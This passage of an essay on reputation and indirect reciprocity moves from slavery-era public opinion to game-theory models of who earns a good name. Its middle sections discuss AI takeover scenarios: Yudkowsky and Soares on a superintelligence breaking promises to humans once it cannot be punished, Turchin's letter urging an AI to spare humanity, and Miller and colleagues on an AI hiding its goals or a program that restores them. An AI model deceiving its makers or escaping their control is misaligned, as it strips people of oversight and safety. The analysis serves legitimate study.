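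Both cities treated some acts as outrages and others as ordinary, and the ordinary ones included selling a man away from his children. Public opinion did protect slaves, and for someone like Mary that protection could have meant the difference between eating and starving. But it protected them only from acts that the free population considered indecent in a slaveholder.

### How the circle of judges can change

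That idea could change. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asks why people gave up practices such as duelling, foot-binding in China and the Atlantic slave trade. The moral arguments against these practices were old and familiar by the time they ended. Appiah thinks change came when people began to find them dishonourable. Late in the nineteenth century, Chinese reformers complained that foot-binding made their country ridiculous to foreigners. In Britain, many working people came to see slavery as an insult to labour, and therefore to themselves.

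New judges helped end both foot-binding and British slavery, without the victims having to gain the power to repay anyone. Chinese officials had begun to care about the opinion of foreign powers, which did not bind feet, and British politicians had begun to care about the opinion of workers, who owned no slaves. New judges help the weak only if they don't take part in the practice themselves and are strong enough for others to want their respect. Foot-binding might have lasted longer if the foreigners whom China wanted to impress had bound feet too.

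### Honour across a gap in power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply an argument of this kind to artificial intelligence in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that people could still shut down. It promises that if people let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people should refuse, because the AI would not keep its word.

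One of Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons is based on how human honour evolved. A reputation for keeping promises brings better deals, but those gains come far in the future, and genes for keeping promises only when it was beneficial were hard to evolve. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve, and this dislike is why people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. An AI could pursue a good reputation by calculation whenever one was useful, without the dislike. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI systems, would arrive at the same shortcut as evolution. If it did produce some attachment to promises, they expect it to differ from the human kind in ways that would not help us.

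Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honour often fails across large differences in power. Europeans made treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them once those nations could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with a puzzle about repeated games. If two players know that they will meet exactly ten times, neither has anything to fear from cheating in the tenth round, because the other will have no later round in which to retaliate. The Europeans believed they had reached the last round. Their rivals already distrusted them, and any further reputation they lost by betraying Native Americans was evidently too little to stop them. A superintelligence that nobody could punish would likewise have nothing to fear from cheating anyone.

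The AI could offer to bind itself, but people would have no way to check that it had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If the buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones, he should buy only if at least four in five of the cars on offer work. He is even worse off if the salesmen can tell that he knows nothing about cars, because they will show him the broken ones.

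Minds that could inspect each other would not have this problem. Researchers at the institute wrote a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different. Two superintelligences might bind each other in a similar way. They would then keep their word to those able to verify it, which would leave out people, who cannot read an AI's mind well enough.

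Yudkowsky and Soares think people should keep their promises to AI systems. In their view, agents owe each other fair dealing if they can talk to each other or choose how to act based on what the other does, whether or not they are conscious. This rule would cover an alien but not a newborn, whose claims on us would have to rest on something else.

### A reply from Baltimore

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some colonists mostly kept their treaties, that some rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously, and that a weaker AI trained to talk like an honourable person might keep its deals. A critic can build on this, because the people who train AI systems, unlike evolution, can deliberately include cases in which cheating the helpless would benefit the system. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such training is likely to fail as the system grows far more intelligent, because the mature system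 would be in effect a different person, no more bound by the earlier one's promises than most adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. The disagreement is over whether honesty learned by a weaker system survives large gains in ability, and colonial history cannot settle that.

History does bear on their other claim, that honour fails because of the gap in power. Masters in Baltimore and on the Eastern Shore had much the same power over their slaves, but Douglass found that they used it differently because different people were watching. A wide gap in power therefore does not put the strong party in the last round, as long as it still needs the good opinion of someone who minds how it treats the weak. The colonists who broke treaties were surrounded by people who also wanted the land, and Lloyd was surrounded by other slaveholders. An AI system with power over humans could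 be in either position if it still depended on other AI systems or on institutions that people controlled, depending on whether they minded how it treated humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate a weakness in this reply when they describe a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Under partner choice, a man who betrays the helpless loses standing because observers have to guess his character from his conduct. AI systems that could read each other's minds would not have to guess, so they could see that one of them kept its promises to anyone able to check them and broke its promises to humans, and still trust it. Better inspection would then leave humans worse off, unless some of the inspectors cared about humans for their own sake.

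## The view that powerful observers will reward mercy

On this view, even an AI system that humans could no longer resist would have a selfish reason to treat them well. There may be other agents as strong as it is, or stronger, such as alien civilisations or the AI systems they have built. If it ever meets them, they will want to know whether to trust it, and how it treated the people who made it may be the best evidence they have. Supporters usually imagine a paperclip maximizer, a stock example of a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and try to show that it would end up with more paperclips if it let people live.

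### A letter to the machine

Alexey Turchin (2017) addressed *Message to Any Future AI* to the AI itself, giving it about 40 reasons not to exterminate humanity. He published it because he expects any AI that is trying to improve itself to read what people have written about AI. He wrote for what he calls a "Young AI", one that has passed human ability but is still vulnerable. He regards the text as a last resort, and guessed that publishing it would raise humanity's chances of survival by about one percent.

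Many of Turchin's reasons concern observers. One is that the AI may be living in a simulation whose makers want to see how it behaves. In his 2021 revision, he argues that they would learn most from its behaviour towards humans, because an agent shows its real character in how it treats the weak. He notes that people also judge one another by how they treat pets, children or employees.

Commenting on an early draft, Donald Hobson objected that an AI which cares only about the real world would ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation. Nothing it does in a simulation will make a real paperclip, so it may as well act as if its world were real. Turchin replied that the real world may have observers too. An alien AI, or another AI that people had built in secret, might find out what the first AI had done and trust it less in later deals.

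Turchin also compares the AI to the hitchhiker in a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her there. Once he is in town, he has no reason to pay. Humans are in the driver's position, because they will already have created the AI and can't make it return the favor. An observer who saw it refuse would learn how it treats obligations that nobody can enforce.

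Turchin therefore proposes a bargain among three parties. People build the AI, the AI spends at least a thousandth of its resources on their welfare, and, Turchin assumes, distant observers accept this as evidence that the AI is trustworthy.

One reader objected that an AI would discount the whole text because its author obviously wanted to live. Turchin answered that some of his points do not depend on his motives. If a man offers ten paperclips in return for his life, his wish to live is a reason to believe he will hand them over.

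### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises.

1. An AI that could destroy humanity cannot be sure that no other powerful agent will find out how it treated people.
2. Such an agent could do the AI a great deal of good or harm.
3. **(The assessment rule.)** Such an agent would treat the AI better if it had spared people than if it had not.
4. Sparing people costs the AI very little.

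If all four premises are true, the AI should spare people. The third premise contains the assessment rule, since only it concerns what observers approve of. The other three establish what the AI stands to gain or lose, and they would be just as true if the observers admired cruelty.

The condition for helping in the donation game can be adapted to this case. The AI gains by sparing people if

chance of being observed × credit for mercy × value of a good name > cost of mercy.

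Turchin puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 50% or more, the chance that the simulation is a test of its behaviour at 10%, and the chance that the test is about whether it harms its creators at 10%. Multiplied together, these give at least a 0.5% chance that it is being tested on how it treats its creators. If it fails the test, the simulation's makers switch it off, so a good reputation is worth everything it has. He thinks that looking after humanity would take less than a millionth of its resources, which for an AI in control of a galaxy would still be the energy of 100,000 stars. If mercy earns full credit, its expected benefit is at least 5,000 times the share of resources it would use.

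The AI would therefore do better to spare people even if the credit were tiny, as long as it was positive. If the AI thought observers even slightly more likely to punish mercy than to reward it, the same large stakes would give it a reason to kill. This is an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. A sceptic can always imagine a god who punishes believers.

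Turchin replies that the two mistakes are not equally bad. An AI that spares people can still kill them later, whereas one that kills them cannot reverse its decision. This is a good reason to wait, but it weakens as the AI learns more about who else exists. This reasoning also doesn't require the AI to keep anyone alive in the meantime. Turchin suggests that an AI that urgently needed human atoms could store people's minds and recreate the Earth when resources were more plentiful.

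### How an AI's goals might show

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use a story about a paperclip maximizer to explain why observers might care how an AI treats others. The maximizer expects its programmers to switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it would break the promise as soon as it was safe, so it rewrites its goals to give their wishes half the weight. Then it realises that agents it does not care about "will rightly fear it", so it divides the weight equally among paperclips, its programmers and humanity. As a result, it no longer wants to kill everyone by the time it is able to.

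Miller and colleagues think an AI would do this only if it expected doing so to further its old goals, cared how other agents treated it, and had goals that they could at least partly observe. Its conduct might reveal its goals even if it hid its code. An AI spread across light years would find its goals especially hard to hide, because it would have to store its code in many places and keep up the same deception in all of them. If it expected to meet its equals one day, it might conclude that they could infer something about its goals from how it had treated life on Earth.

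This would resolve Turchin's worry that kindness feigned for an observer will stop when the observer can no longer enforce it. An AI that had really changed its goals would stay kind, as the one in the story does.

Miller and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. An AI that can rewrite itself has less to lose by breaking a promise, since it can make itself trustworthy afterwards and show its new code to the next partner. Other agents would know this and give its reputation less weight. The AI might also hide a program that would later restore its old goals, so other agents would look for evidence that is hard to fake. Its record would matter most to observers who could see its past actions but not its code, and who knew that it could not easily change.

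The mechanism also depends on how strong the AI's rivals are. If it is by far the strongest agent around, Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its original goals, however pointless. If competition is so fierce that falling slightly behind means death, each AI would have to give up nearly all its original goals to win over the others. Miller and colleagues compare this to choosing an ally. If Bill puts 50% of the weight of his goals on not betraying his friends and Cindy puts 51%, you would choose Cindy. But you would choose her for her loyalty to friends, and she could still rob everybody else. AIs on the edge of survival could also keep humans only if doing so gained them more resources than it used.

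### A rule for aliens

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes that people broadcast the assessment rule themselves. They would use radio telescopes to warn other civilisations that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI, and advise them never to run code or build anything from a message from Earth until they have checked who controls the planet. The message could also ask them to treat an AI more favourably if it "has treated its creators well", and promise that people would do the same for any AI they create.

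The broadcast could influence the AI even if nobody received it, because the AI would probably learn of it from its training data and have to allow for the chance that somebody had. The proposal therefore favours distant targets such as the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. A signal would take about 5 million years to travel there and back, and an AI on Earth could not conclude anything from silence before then.

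This rule is closest to image scoring, because recipients of the message would judge an AI by what it did to its creators, without considering whether they deserved it. But the rule protects only creators. An AI could look after every human being, exterminate the elephants and the inhabitants of every other planet it reached, and still qualify for favourable treatment. Turchin's hitchhiker has a similarly narrow obligation. He owes the driver money because she rescued him, and would owe her just as much if she were rich. An obligation to one's makers differs from mercy to the weak, though humans facing an AI would be both its makers and the weaker party.

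The broadcast also has a drawback, which the proposal acknowledges. Aliens who took the warning seriously would distrust all later signals from Earth, so an AI that had treated people well would have trouble proving that it had earned its reward.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts with the observers. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he argues that human civilisation probably exists within a "cosmic host", meaning whatever agents have preferences that dominate at the largest scale. The host could consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the makers of a simulation, or a god. Bostrom thinks it probably exists because there are so many ways it could. For instance, the universe may be infinite or one of many, or we may be living in a simulation.

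The host may have norms, as clubs and countries do. It could influence places it cannot reach if their inhabitants care about what happens in places it controls, because it would predict their behaviour and act accordingly, and they would take this into account. One member of the host might also want us to act in a certain way because it expects another member to respond to our choice.

Bostrom concludes from this that people have prudential and moral reasons to build a superintelligence that will be a "good cosmic citizen", one that is cooperative, modest and respectful of the host's norms. He does not say that those norms require the strong to be kind to the weak. He allows that the host may care about the welfare of individuals in regions it doesn't control, and he considers what would follow if it cared about present-day humans, animals or simple AIs, but he leaves open whether it does.

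Bostrom comes closest to discussing mercy in an example about a railway sleeping compartment. If all the other passengers want the window open, you may have a moral reason to respect their wishes, even if you are strong enough to impose your own. The example concerns a strong person's duty to weaker ones, but Bostrom uses it to explain why humans should defer to the host, which is far stronger than they are. Turchin, by contrast, asks the strong to spare the weak.

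Some of the possibilities Bostrom lists would be bad for the weak. The host's norms might give more votes to powerful civilisations, or one vote for each unit of energy a civilisation commands. He thinks people should not insist on whichever scheme they find fairest if it conflicts with the cosmic order. The host might prefer that humans keep control of their AI, because human desires are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people, for example, would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. But if AIs that escape their makers' control tend to end up with the same goal, and most of the host consists of such AIs, the host might prefer that humans lose control of theirs.

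### What the observers are supposed to reward

| Source | Who judges | What earns a good name | Which of the four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin | Makers of simulations, aliens, other AIs | Sparing the weak and repaying one's makers | None |
| Miller and colleagues | Other powerful AIs | Having goals that do not threaten the observer | None |
| *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* | Civilisations that receive the message | Treating one's creators well | Image scoring, for creators only |
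| Bostrom | The cosmic host | Respecting the host's norms, whatever they are | None stated |

Turchin and Miller et al. rely on partner choice, which would lead observers to reward mercy only if AIs that spare the weak also tend to be reliable partners. British players who paid to help a stranger returned more of the money that others entrusted to them, but people may help strangers and repay trust out of the same feelings. An AI might honour every contract and have no feeling for those who cannot make one. Nobody has shown that mercy and reliability go together in minds that evolution did not shape.

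None of the four sources covers observers who apply simple standing or stern judging. If such observers thought badly of humans, the third premise would be false.

### Whether anyone is watching

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. One critic of broadcasting a warning to aliens argues that if they were common, they would have filled the galaxies by now. The critic adds that the warning has close to zero chance of helping anyone, because aliens would have to hear it in the couple of centuries between inventing radio and either destroying themselves or growing wiser. A defender replies that sending the message costs little and could do enormous good. Another defender adds that a more advanced civilisation could still help humans, though it might be too far away.

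Advanced civilisations might also exist without caring what happens here. They might stay at home, hide from one another, or lie dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Some might refuse on principle to interfere. Those that did care might be unable to check what had happened. They would probably first meet an expanding AI at the edge of its territory, and by then Earth could be deep inside it. If the AI had wiped people out and recreated them for the meeting, the civilisations might still detect this from human broadcasts sent before the extinction, if they had picked them up. They would find it much harder to learn how the AI had treated people over thousands of years.

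Turchin answers that the AI cannot rule out observers. Aliens may already be watching Earth as keepers watch a zoo, in which case killing the animals would be unwise. In the online discussion of the *Message*, he compares the AI to a child at school. Children who behave well become known for it, even if they can't predict how word will spread. A child who behaves badly only when he is sure nobody will find out has to foresee every way he could be discovered, and Turchin thinks it is easier to be decent from the start. Another participant suggested that humans have a similar reason to give up eating meat, since they too may one day want to prove themselves to stronger agents.

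A superintelligence would be much better than a schoolchild at working out who might be watching. If it explored for millions of years and met nobody, it would have less and less reason to behave as if it were being watched. But humans would have had those millions of years, far more than they could expect from an AI that never considered whether anyone was watching.

### Whether the observers would mind

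The observers may not care about the weak. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of their online supplement, that most possible minds would not value a universe with room for many kinds of mind. If most observers were AIs that had disposed of their own makers, they would have no more reason to object than Colonel Lloyd's slaveholding neighbours did.

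Turchin has a reply to this as well. A powerful AI will probably want to build successors, and it will then face the problem that humans face now. He thinks it would test its successors in simulations to see whether they would spare their makers. He also thinks the best way to pass on that disposition is to have it oneself, so an AI that had killed its makers would set a poor example. This gives observers a reason to care how creators are treated, but again no reason to care how other weak beings are treated.

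Even observers who approved of mercy might be satisfied with very little of it. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a reply to an open letter that asked a future AI to preserve humanity, concedes that some of the letter's arguments are good reasons to keep some humans, but denies that they require keeping anything like the present number. A few thousand people in a well-run enclosure might be enough to satisfy an alien observer.

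Turchin wants much more than this. His minimum includes preventing death and unbearable suffering, leaving people free, and making a world that most people now alive would not consider a hell. He adds that other superintelligent AIs should agree that it qualifies. He expects an AI to have no reason to torture people, because torture would spoil any trade in which it offered them to aliens or to the makers of its simulation. This reasoning relies on the third premise, that the buyers want happy humans.

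### Norms and commands

Agents have a norm when several of them know a standard, expect one another to keep to it, and uphold it by restraining themselves or by acting against those who break it. If a rule holds only because one party is strong enough to impose it almost effortlessly, that is domination. The cosmic host might have rules of either kind. If its members were roughly equal and had to deal with one another, they could develop norms much as people do. If one member were far stronger than the rest, it would get its way, and the others couldn't make it follow its own rules.

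An AI trying to predict whether mercy will be rewarded can work out something about a norm among equals, because such a norm has to suit most of those who keep it, but very little about the wishes of a single dominant power, which might protect the weak and later lose interest in them. Distance makes prediction harder, because civilisations too far apart to communicate could share norms only by predicting how the others would reason, and they could do this reliably only with minds similar to their own.

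Bostrom's definition of the host covers both cases, and he would say that an AI has reasons to comply in either. If the host can affect the AI's interests, the AI has a prudential reason to comply, whatever the origin of the rules. He argues that it can also have a moral reason, just as a guest has reason to follow house rules even if they seem odd, and an immigrant has reason to obey laws he had no part in making.

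So far, however, nobody can ask the host what its rules are, as an ordinary guest could. Bostrom suggests imagining how a dispute would look to an observer with no stake in it, and keeping one's options open until one can consult the host or knows as much as it does. An AI that followed the second suggestion would have Turchin's reason to leave humans alive for the time being, but it still would not know whether the host would approve.

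## Whether someone unable to give can keep a good name

Most of the assessment rules that make cooperation stable give a donor credit for helping someone only if that person has a good name. People earn their names by how they respond to requests for help, so observers have to decide how to judge someone who has nothing to give when asked.

Observers could count someone who is unable to give as having refused, as image scoring does. They could excuse her and leave her reputation unchanged. Or they could give her a neutral reputation and let each donor decide whether to help people with neutral reputations.

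### Ten rounds with nothing to give

Suppose Ruth is bedridden and has no money. Everyone else can give, and helps only people with good names. Help adds 5 to the recipient's payoff and takes 1 from the giver's, as before. Observers apply simple standing, under which the only bad act is refusing to help someone with a good name. Ruth starts with a good name. In odd rounds she needs help, and in even rounds somebody asks her for it.

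| Round | What happens | Her name afterwards, if observers count her as refusing | Help she gets | Her name afterwards, if they excuse her | Help she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth needs help | Good | 5 | Good | 5 |
| 2 | Carol, who has a good name, asks her | Bad | | Good | |
| 3 | Ruth needs help | Bad | 0 | Good | 5 |
| 4 | David, who has a good name, asks her | Bad | | Good | |
| 5 | Ruth needs help | Bad | 0 | Good | 5 |
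| 6 | Ben, who has a bad name, asks her | Good | | Good | |
| 7 | Ruth needs help | Good | 5 | Good | 5 |
| 8 | Emma, who has a good name, asks her | Bad | | Good | |
| 9 | Ruth needs help | Bad | 0 | Good | 5 |
| 10 | Frank, who has a good name, asks her | Bad | | Good | |
| Total | | | 10 | | 25 |

If observers count Ruth as refusing, she has a bad name, so the donors she meets in rounds 3, 5 and 9 turn her away and keep their good names. Helping her would have earned them no credit. If observers excuse her, those three donors would lose their good names by refusing, so they help. Their payoffs fall by 3 in total, and hers rises by 15.

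Ruth recovers her good name in round 6 only because Ben has a bad one, which makes it acceptable to refuse him. In a long game, she would have a good name about as often as the people who ask her for help have bad ones. Under image scoring, shunning and four of the leading eight (L1, L2, L7 and L8), even refusing Ben would not restore her name, because she would have to help somebody, which she can never do.

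### Believing an excuse

Ben could avoid helping by saying that he has nothing to give either. If observers believed everyone who said so, he would save 1 on each turn as donor and lose nothing. A good name is worth 5, so pretending stops being worthwhile only if observers detect more than one in five false excuses. Any check strict enough to do that will probably also reject some true excuses. If it exposes 30% of pretenders and wrongly rejects 10% of people like Ruth, Ben saves 1 by pretending but loses 1.5 on average, and Ruth gets an average of 4.5 instead of 5 for each turn in need.

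Image scorers avoid the problem because they need to know only what a donor did. Under a standing rule, according to *A tale of two defectors*, observers also need to know what she intended. Marietta Leina distinguishes disability that everyone knows about from disability that only the disabled person knows about, and she calls the solution to the public case "honorary good standing". Ruth might qualify, since her neighbours can see that she is bedridden, but someone with a hidden illness or secret debts might not.

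An observer choosing a partner can have an even stronger reason to ignore excuses. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models a setting where people sometimes have a good excuse for not contributing, but observers can't be sure when. Observers who doubt someone's loyalty may insist that he show it through a sacrifice, even when he claims a legitimate excuse. They want to know whether he would give something up for them later, and they can't learn that from an excuse, even a true one.

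Vampire bats have an easier version of the problem, because hunger is temporary. A bat starves after about two nights without feeding, so a well-fed bat sometimes regurgitates blood for a hungry roost-mate. Whitlock, Davis and Yeaman, in *The costs and benefits of resource sharing*, model a bat that stops giving to a partner only if she was hungry last time, the partner had fed, it gave her nothing and she remembers this. A hungry partner that gave nothing has an excuse. Among such bats, cheats cannot spread if

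c/b < s² × m × f,

where s is each bat's chance of surviving until the next meeting, m is the chance that a refusal is remembered, and f is the chance that a fed bat and a hungry one were in each other's position last time.

Suppose each bat feeds on half of nights, survives to the next meeting 95% of the time and never forgets. If one night's luck doesn't affect the next, f is one quarter, and sharing is stable if the meal is worth more than about 4.4 times what the giver loses by sharing it. If a bat's luck changes only one night in ten, f is one hundredth, and the meal has to be worth about 110 times the giver's loss. If luck never changes, sharing isn't stable, however valuable the meal is.

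This calculation is for pairs that meet repeatedly, but Whitlock and colleagues conclude that indirect reciprocity also needs people's fortunes to reverse while others still remember who gave. So although an excuse protects Ruth's name, the name only helps her with donors who may one day be in need, because other donors have no use for the help that a good name brings.

### Phenotypic defectors

In 1999 Arnon Lotem, Michael Fishman and Lewi Stone introduced "phenotypic defectors" into the theory of indirect reciprocity. Roberts defines these as individuals who have a genetic basis for cooperation but can only defect. They might be too young, too sick or too poor to help. Under image scoring, observers give them the same bad name as anyone else who doesn't help. Lotem and his colleagues found that phenotypic defectors make cooperation among the others more stable.

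Sigmund (2012) notes that discriminators do no better than unconditional helpers in a population without mistakes or phenotypic defectors (individuals unable to help). Unconditional helpers can therefore replace discriminators by chance. Once too few discriminators remain, defectors lose little by refusing to help, and cooperation collapses.

Suppose that one person in ten is unable to give and has a bad name as a result. An unconditional helper loses 1 unit of payoff each time she meets such a person, while a discriminator refuses to help and loses nothing. Under simple standing, the discriminator also keeps her good name, so she averages 0.1 more per turn as donor. Unconditional helpers decline, and defectors find few people to exploit.

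Under image scoring the effect should be weaker, because a discriminator damages her own reputation whenever she refuses to help someone. If everyone knows everyone's record, she does better than an unconditional helper only while fewer than one donor in five discriminates. Roberts replicated the result for image scoring in simulations of 10,000 generations. Players helped about 52% of the time without phenotypic defectors (players who are unable to help) and somewhat more often with them. When he let players choose their partners instead, they helped 96% of the time.

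People who cannot give stabilize cooperation by providing discriminators with someone to refuse, so they gain very little from it themselves. The following figures are for one turn as donor and one as recipient in a population of discriminators, a tenth of whom cannot give. They leave out the rare cases where someone like Ruth regains a good name by luck.

| | Observers count inability as refusing | Observers excuse it |
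|---|---|---|
| A person who can give | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| A person who cannot | 0 | 4.5 |
| Average | 3.24 | 3.6 |

Excusing people who cannot give leaves each able person 0.1 worse off. Someone who did not yet know whether she would be able to give would prefer a society that excused inability, since she could expect 3.6 there and 3.24 in one that did not.

But excusing everyone who cannot give would also remove the bad names that give discriminators their advantage over unconditional helpers. Fishman's 2003 extension of the model suggests a solution by including "imperfect individuals", who mean to help but sometimes fail. Sigmund likewise assumes a small probability that any intended act of help fails. These failures leave some people with bad names, which under simple standing is enough to preserve the discriminators' advantage. People who fail occasionally can regain a good name by helping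 someone on their next turn, so the theory does not require a permanent class of people whom everybody refuses to help.

### People who can give only a little

Most poor people can give something, but giving costs them more. Marietta Leina's thesis extends the donation game to a population in which the cost of helping varies. She finds that, under certain conditions, cooperation can still be an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

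Suppose that half the population loses 1 unit of payoff by helping and the other half loses 4, and that observers apply simple standing. If everybody helps people with good names, a good name is worth 5, so everyone gains by helping. If the people who lose 4 stop helping, only half of donors still help, and a good name is worth 2.5. The people who lose 4 then have no reason to start again, while the people who lose 1 keep helping. Both arrangements are stable, but in the second, most of the help goes to people who can easily give it.

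Something like the less inclusive arrangement appeared in Marietta Leina's laboratory experiment, where helping cost half of the participants three times as much as it cost the others. Under Leimar and Hammerstein's version of standing, low-cost participants tended to form cooperative "clubs". The rule supported reciprocal helping better than image scoring did, but largely because low-cost participants rewarded one another.

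*Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (Martinez-Vaquero, 2023) models poor people as having the same rules and intentions as rich people but more often lacking the means to give the help they intend. Observers record each failure as a refusal. Suppose, for example, that half the population is rich and half is poor, and that the rich fail to give 10% of the help they intend while the poor fail to give 50%. Under simple standing, about 92% of the rich and about 62% of the poor end up with good names. Donors who ignore wealth will then help rich people more often than poor ones.

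Martinez-Vaquero asks what happens when intolerant people appear in such a population. An intolerant person always thinks badly of the other group, refuses to help its members, and thinks badly of anyone who does. He finds that inequality helps such people spread. In a disfavoured minority, people who remain tolerant sometimes prioritize helping the rich over their own kind, even when the rich discriminate against them. Redistributing wealth can prevent intolerance from spreading, but only if it makes the population more equal and happens before intolerance has taken over part of it.

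Two of the leading eight, L7 and L8, resist the spread of intolerance in all circumstances. They are also among the rules under which Ruth could never recover from a bad name. Someone who cannot give at all may therefore keep a bad name for life, even under a rule that protects poor people from prejudice.

The models assume that observers look at whether help arrived and ignore what the helper could afford. The psychologists Leor Hackel and Jamil Zaki tested whether people judge this way in two economic games, reported in 2018. They gave participants different amounts of money and let them share it with others. People reciprocated more towards richer givers, even when richer and poorer givers gave the same share of their money, such as $20 out of $100 and $2 out of $10. Richer givers also got better reputations, so other players later invested more money in them.

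Hackel and Zaki explained the difference with a model of how people learn from rewards. Some participants learned about a giver mainly from the sums they received, and others mainly from the giver's generosity. The more weight people put on the sums, the more strongly they favoured the rich. This may be sensible when choosing a partner, because a rich partner of average generosity can do more to help than a generous poor one. But it means a poor person has to give a larger share of what she has to earn the same reputation. Ruth has nothing to give, so neither kind of learner would learn anything good about her from a gift.

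### A neutral name

Observers who gave Ruth a neutral reputation would not have to decide whether to believe her excuse. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, tested how people treat neutral reputations by extending the earlier night-shift experiment, in which one restaurant worker asks another to cover for him. They collected 1,850 responses in Japan. Each participant read one of 18 scenarios, in which the worker who was asked either agreed or refused and each worker had a good, bad or unknown reputation. Participants rated recipients with unknown reputations as neutral.

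Yamamoto and colleagues call the pattern in the donors' ratings "gradating". Helping anybody raises a donor's name by one step, from bad to neutral or from neutral to good. Refusing lowers it by one step, unless the recipient has a bad name, in which case the donor's name doesn't change. The table shows the resulting credit for helping, measured as the number of steps between the name a donor gets by helping and the name she would get by refusing.

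| Donor's name | Recipient has a good name | Recipient has a neutral name | Recipient has a bad name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A donor earns the same credit for helping a person with a neutral name as for helping one with a good name. This is encouraging for newborns and strangers, who have no record, but less so for Ruth, who has one. If observers counted her inability to give as refusing, she would fall from neutral to bad the first time somebody with a neutral or good name asked her for help. She could never regain a neutral name, since only helping raises a name.

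The experiment doesn't show whether people would count it that way, because none of its scenarios involved a worker who could not take the shift. The worker with a bad name rarely covered for others even when he had time, and a donor who refused also had plenty of time. The scenarios also concerned colleagues, who could be expected to help at some point.

If observers did fix Ruth's name at neutral, her treatment would depend on the donors' action rule. Yamamoto and colleagues simulated how action rules spread when everyone assesses by gradating and help is worth three times its cost. There are eight possible rules, since a donor can help or refuse people with each of the three names. In one simulation, 2% of intended help failed and random newcomers entered at a rate of 2%. Defectors spread first. People who helped only those with neutral names then took over, and about a third of requests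 for help succeeded. A strict type that helped only people with good names replaced them. Almost at once, a tolerant type that helped people with good or neutral names replaced the strict type, and nearly everyone then got help.

When 5% of help failed and there were fewer newcomers, the type that lasted helped only people with neutral names. That rule makes some sense under gradating, because a person with a good name can refuse once and still be neutral. Ruth would do well among either of the two lasting types, since both help people with neutral names, but she would get nothing from the strict type. The simulations do not include anyone whose name stays neutral whatever she does, so they cannot show whether Ben would gain by pretending to be such a person.

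### When others' treatment decides a name

In most models, a newborn keeps its initial reputation because it never has a turn as donor. Some newer models also let observers change their opinion of the recipient, whether or not help was given. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, describe all the stable cooperative norms when reputations can change in this way.

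Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, examine 65,536 such norms. Each norm has eight entries for judging donors and eight for judging recipients, and each entry is either good or bad. They find 512 norms that are stable and produce almost full cooperation if the benefit of help is large enough. The donor entries in each of these match those of one of the leading eight. Only two recipient entries are the same in all 512, and both let a person with a good name keep it when she gets help.

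Each of a norm's four entries for a person who was refused help can be either good or bad without making cooperation unstable, so the need for stability doesn't settle whether she should lose her good name. However, Glaubitz and Fu find that cooperation is highest if people with good names keep them after a refusal. Mistakes happen most often between two people with good names, and this norm prevents each mistake from also giving the person refused a bad name.

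They also find a trade-off in how observers judge someone with a bad name after a person with a good name refuses to help her. Under a "forgiving" norm, the refusal itself gives her a good name, while under an unforgiving norm she has to earn one by helping. Forgiving norms lead to more cooperation because people quickly regain a good name after a mistake, but they also let defectors regain one.

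Suppose that half of all reputation changes apply to the donor and half to the recipient. Under a forgiving norm, a defector then has a good name half the time, so he expects 2.5 per turn as recipient and gives nothing, while a cooperator nets 4. If only one change in ten applied to the donor, the defector would have a good name nine times in ten and get 4.5, and defectors would take over. Cooperators do better than defectors only if the share of changes that apply to donors exceeds c/b, which is one fifth here.

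Ruth would have a good name half the time too, because a forgiving norm treats her the same as a defector. Her total would still depend on the order of events. In the ten rounds above, the forgiving norm would not have changed it. Each refusal would have restored her name, but somebody then asked her for help before she next needed any.

Glaubitz and Fu assume that everyone adopts one observer's opinion. A larger search lets each observer form a private opinion. Researchers from Kobe University, the Japanese institute RIKEN and the Interdisciplinary Transformation University published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Nautilus' *How We Decide Who Deserves Our Help* (2026) reports that they used a supercomputer to test more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were both stable and highly cooperative. In all 61, observers change their opinion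 of the recipient as well as the donor.

Private opinions tend to drift apart, as one disagreement leads to another. If Carol and David disagree about Ben, but both see Anna help him and conclude that he must deserve help, they agree about him again without talking to each other. Tham Yukari Jessica, one of the researchers, similarly explains in Nautilus that someone who sees Bob help Charlie can infer that Bob, at least, considers Charlie worth helping.

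The same inference can harm a person whom others neglect. Tham warns that people may bully or exclude someone only because others already do.

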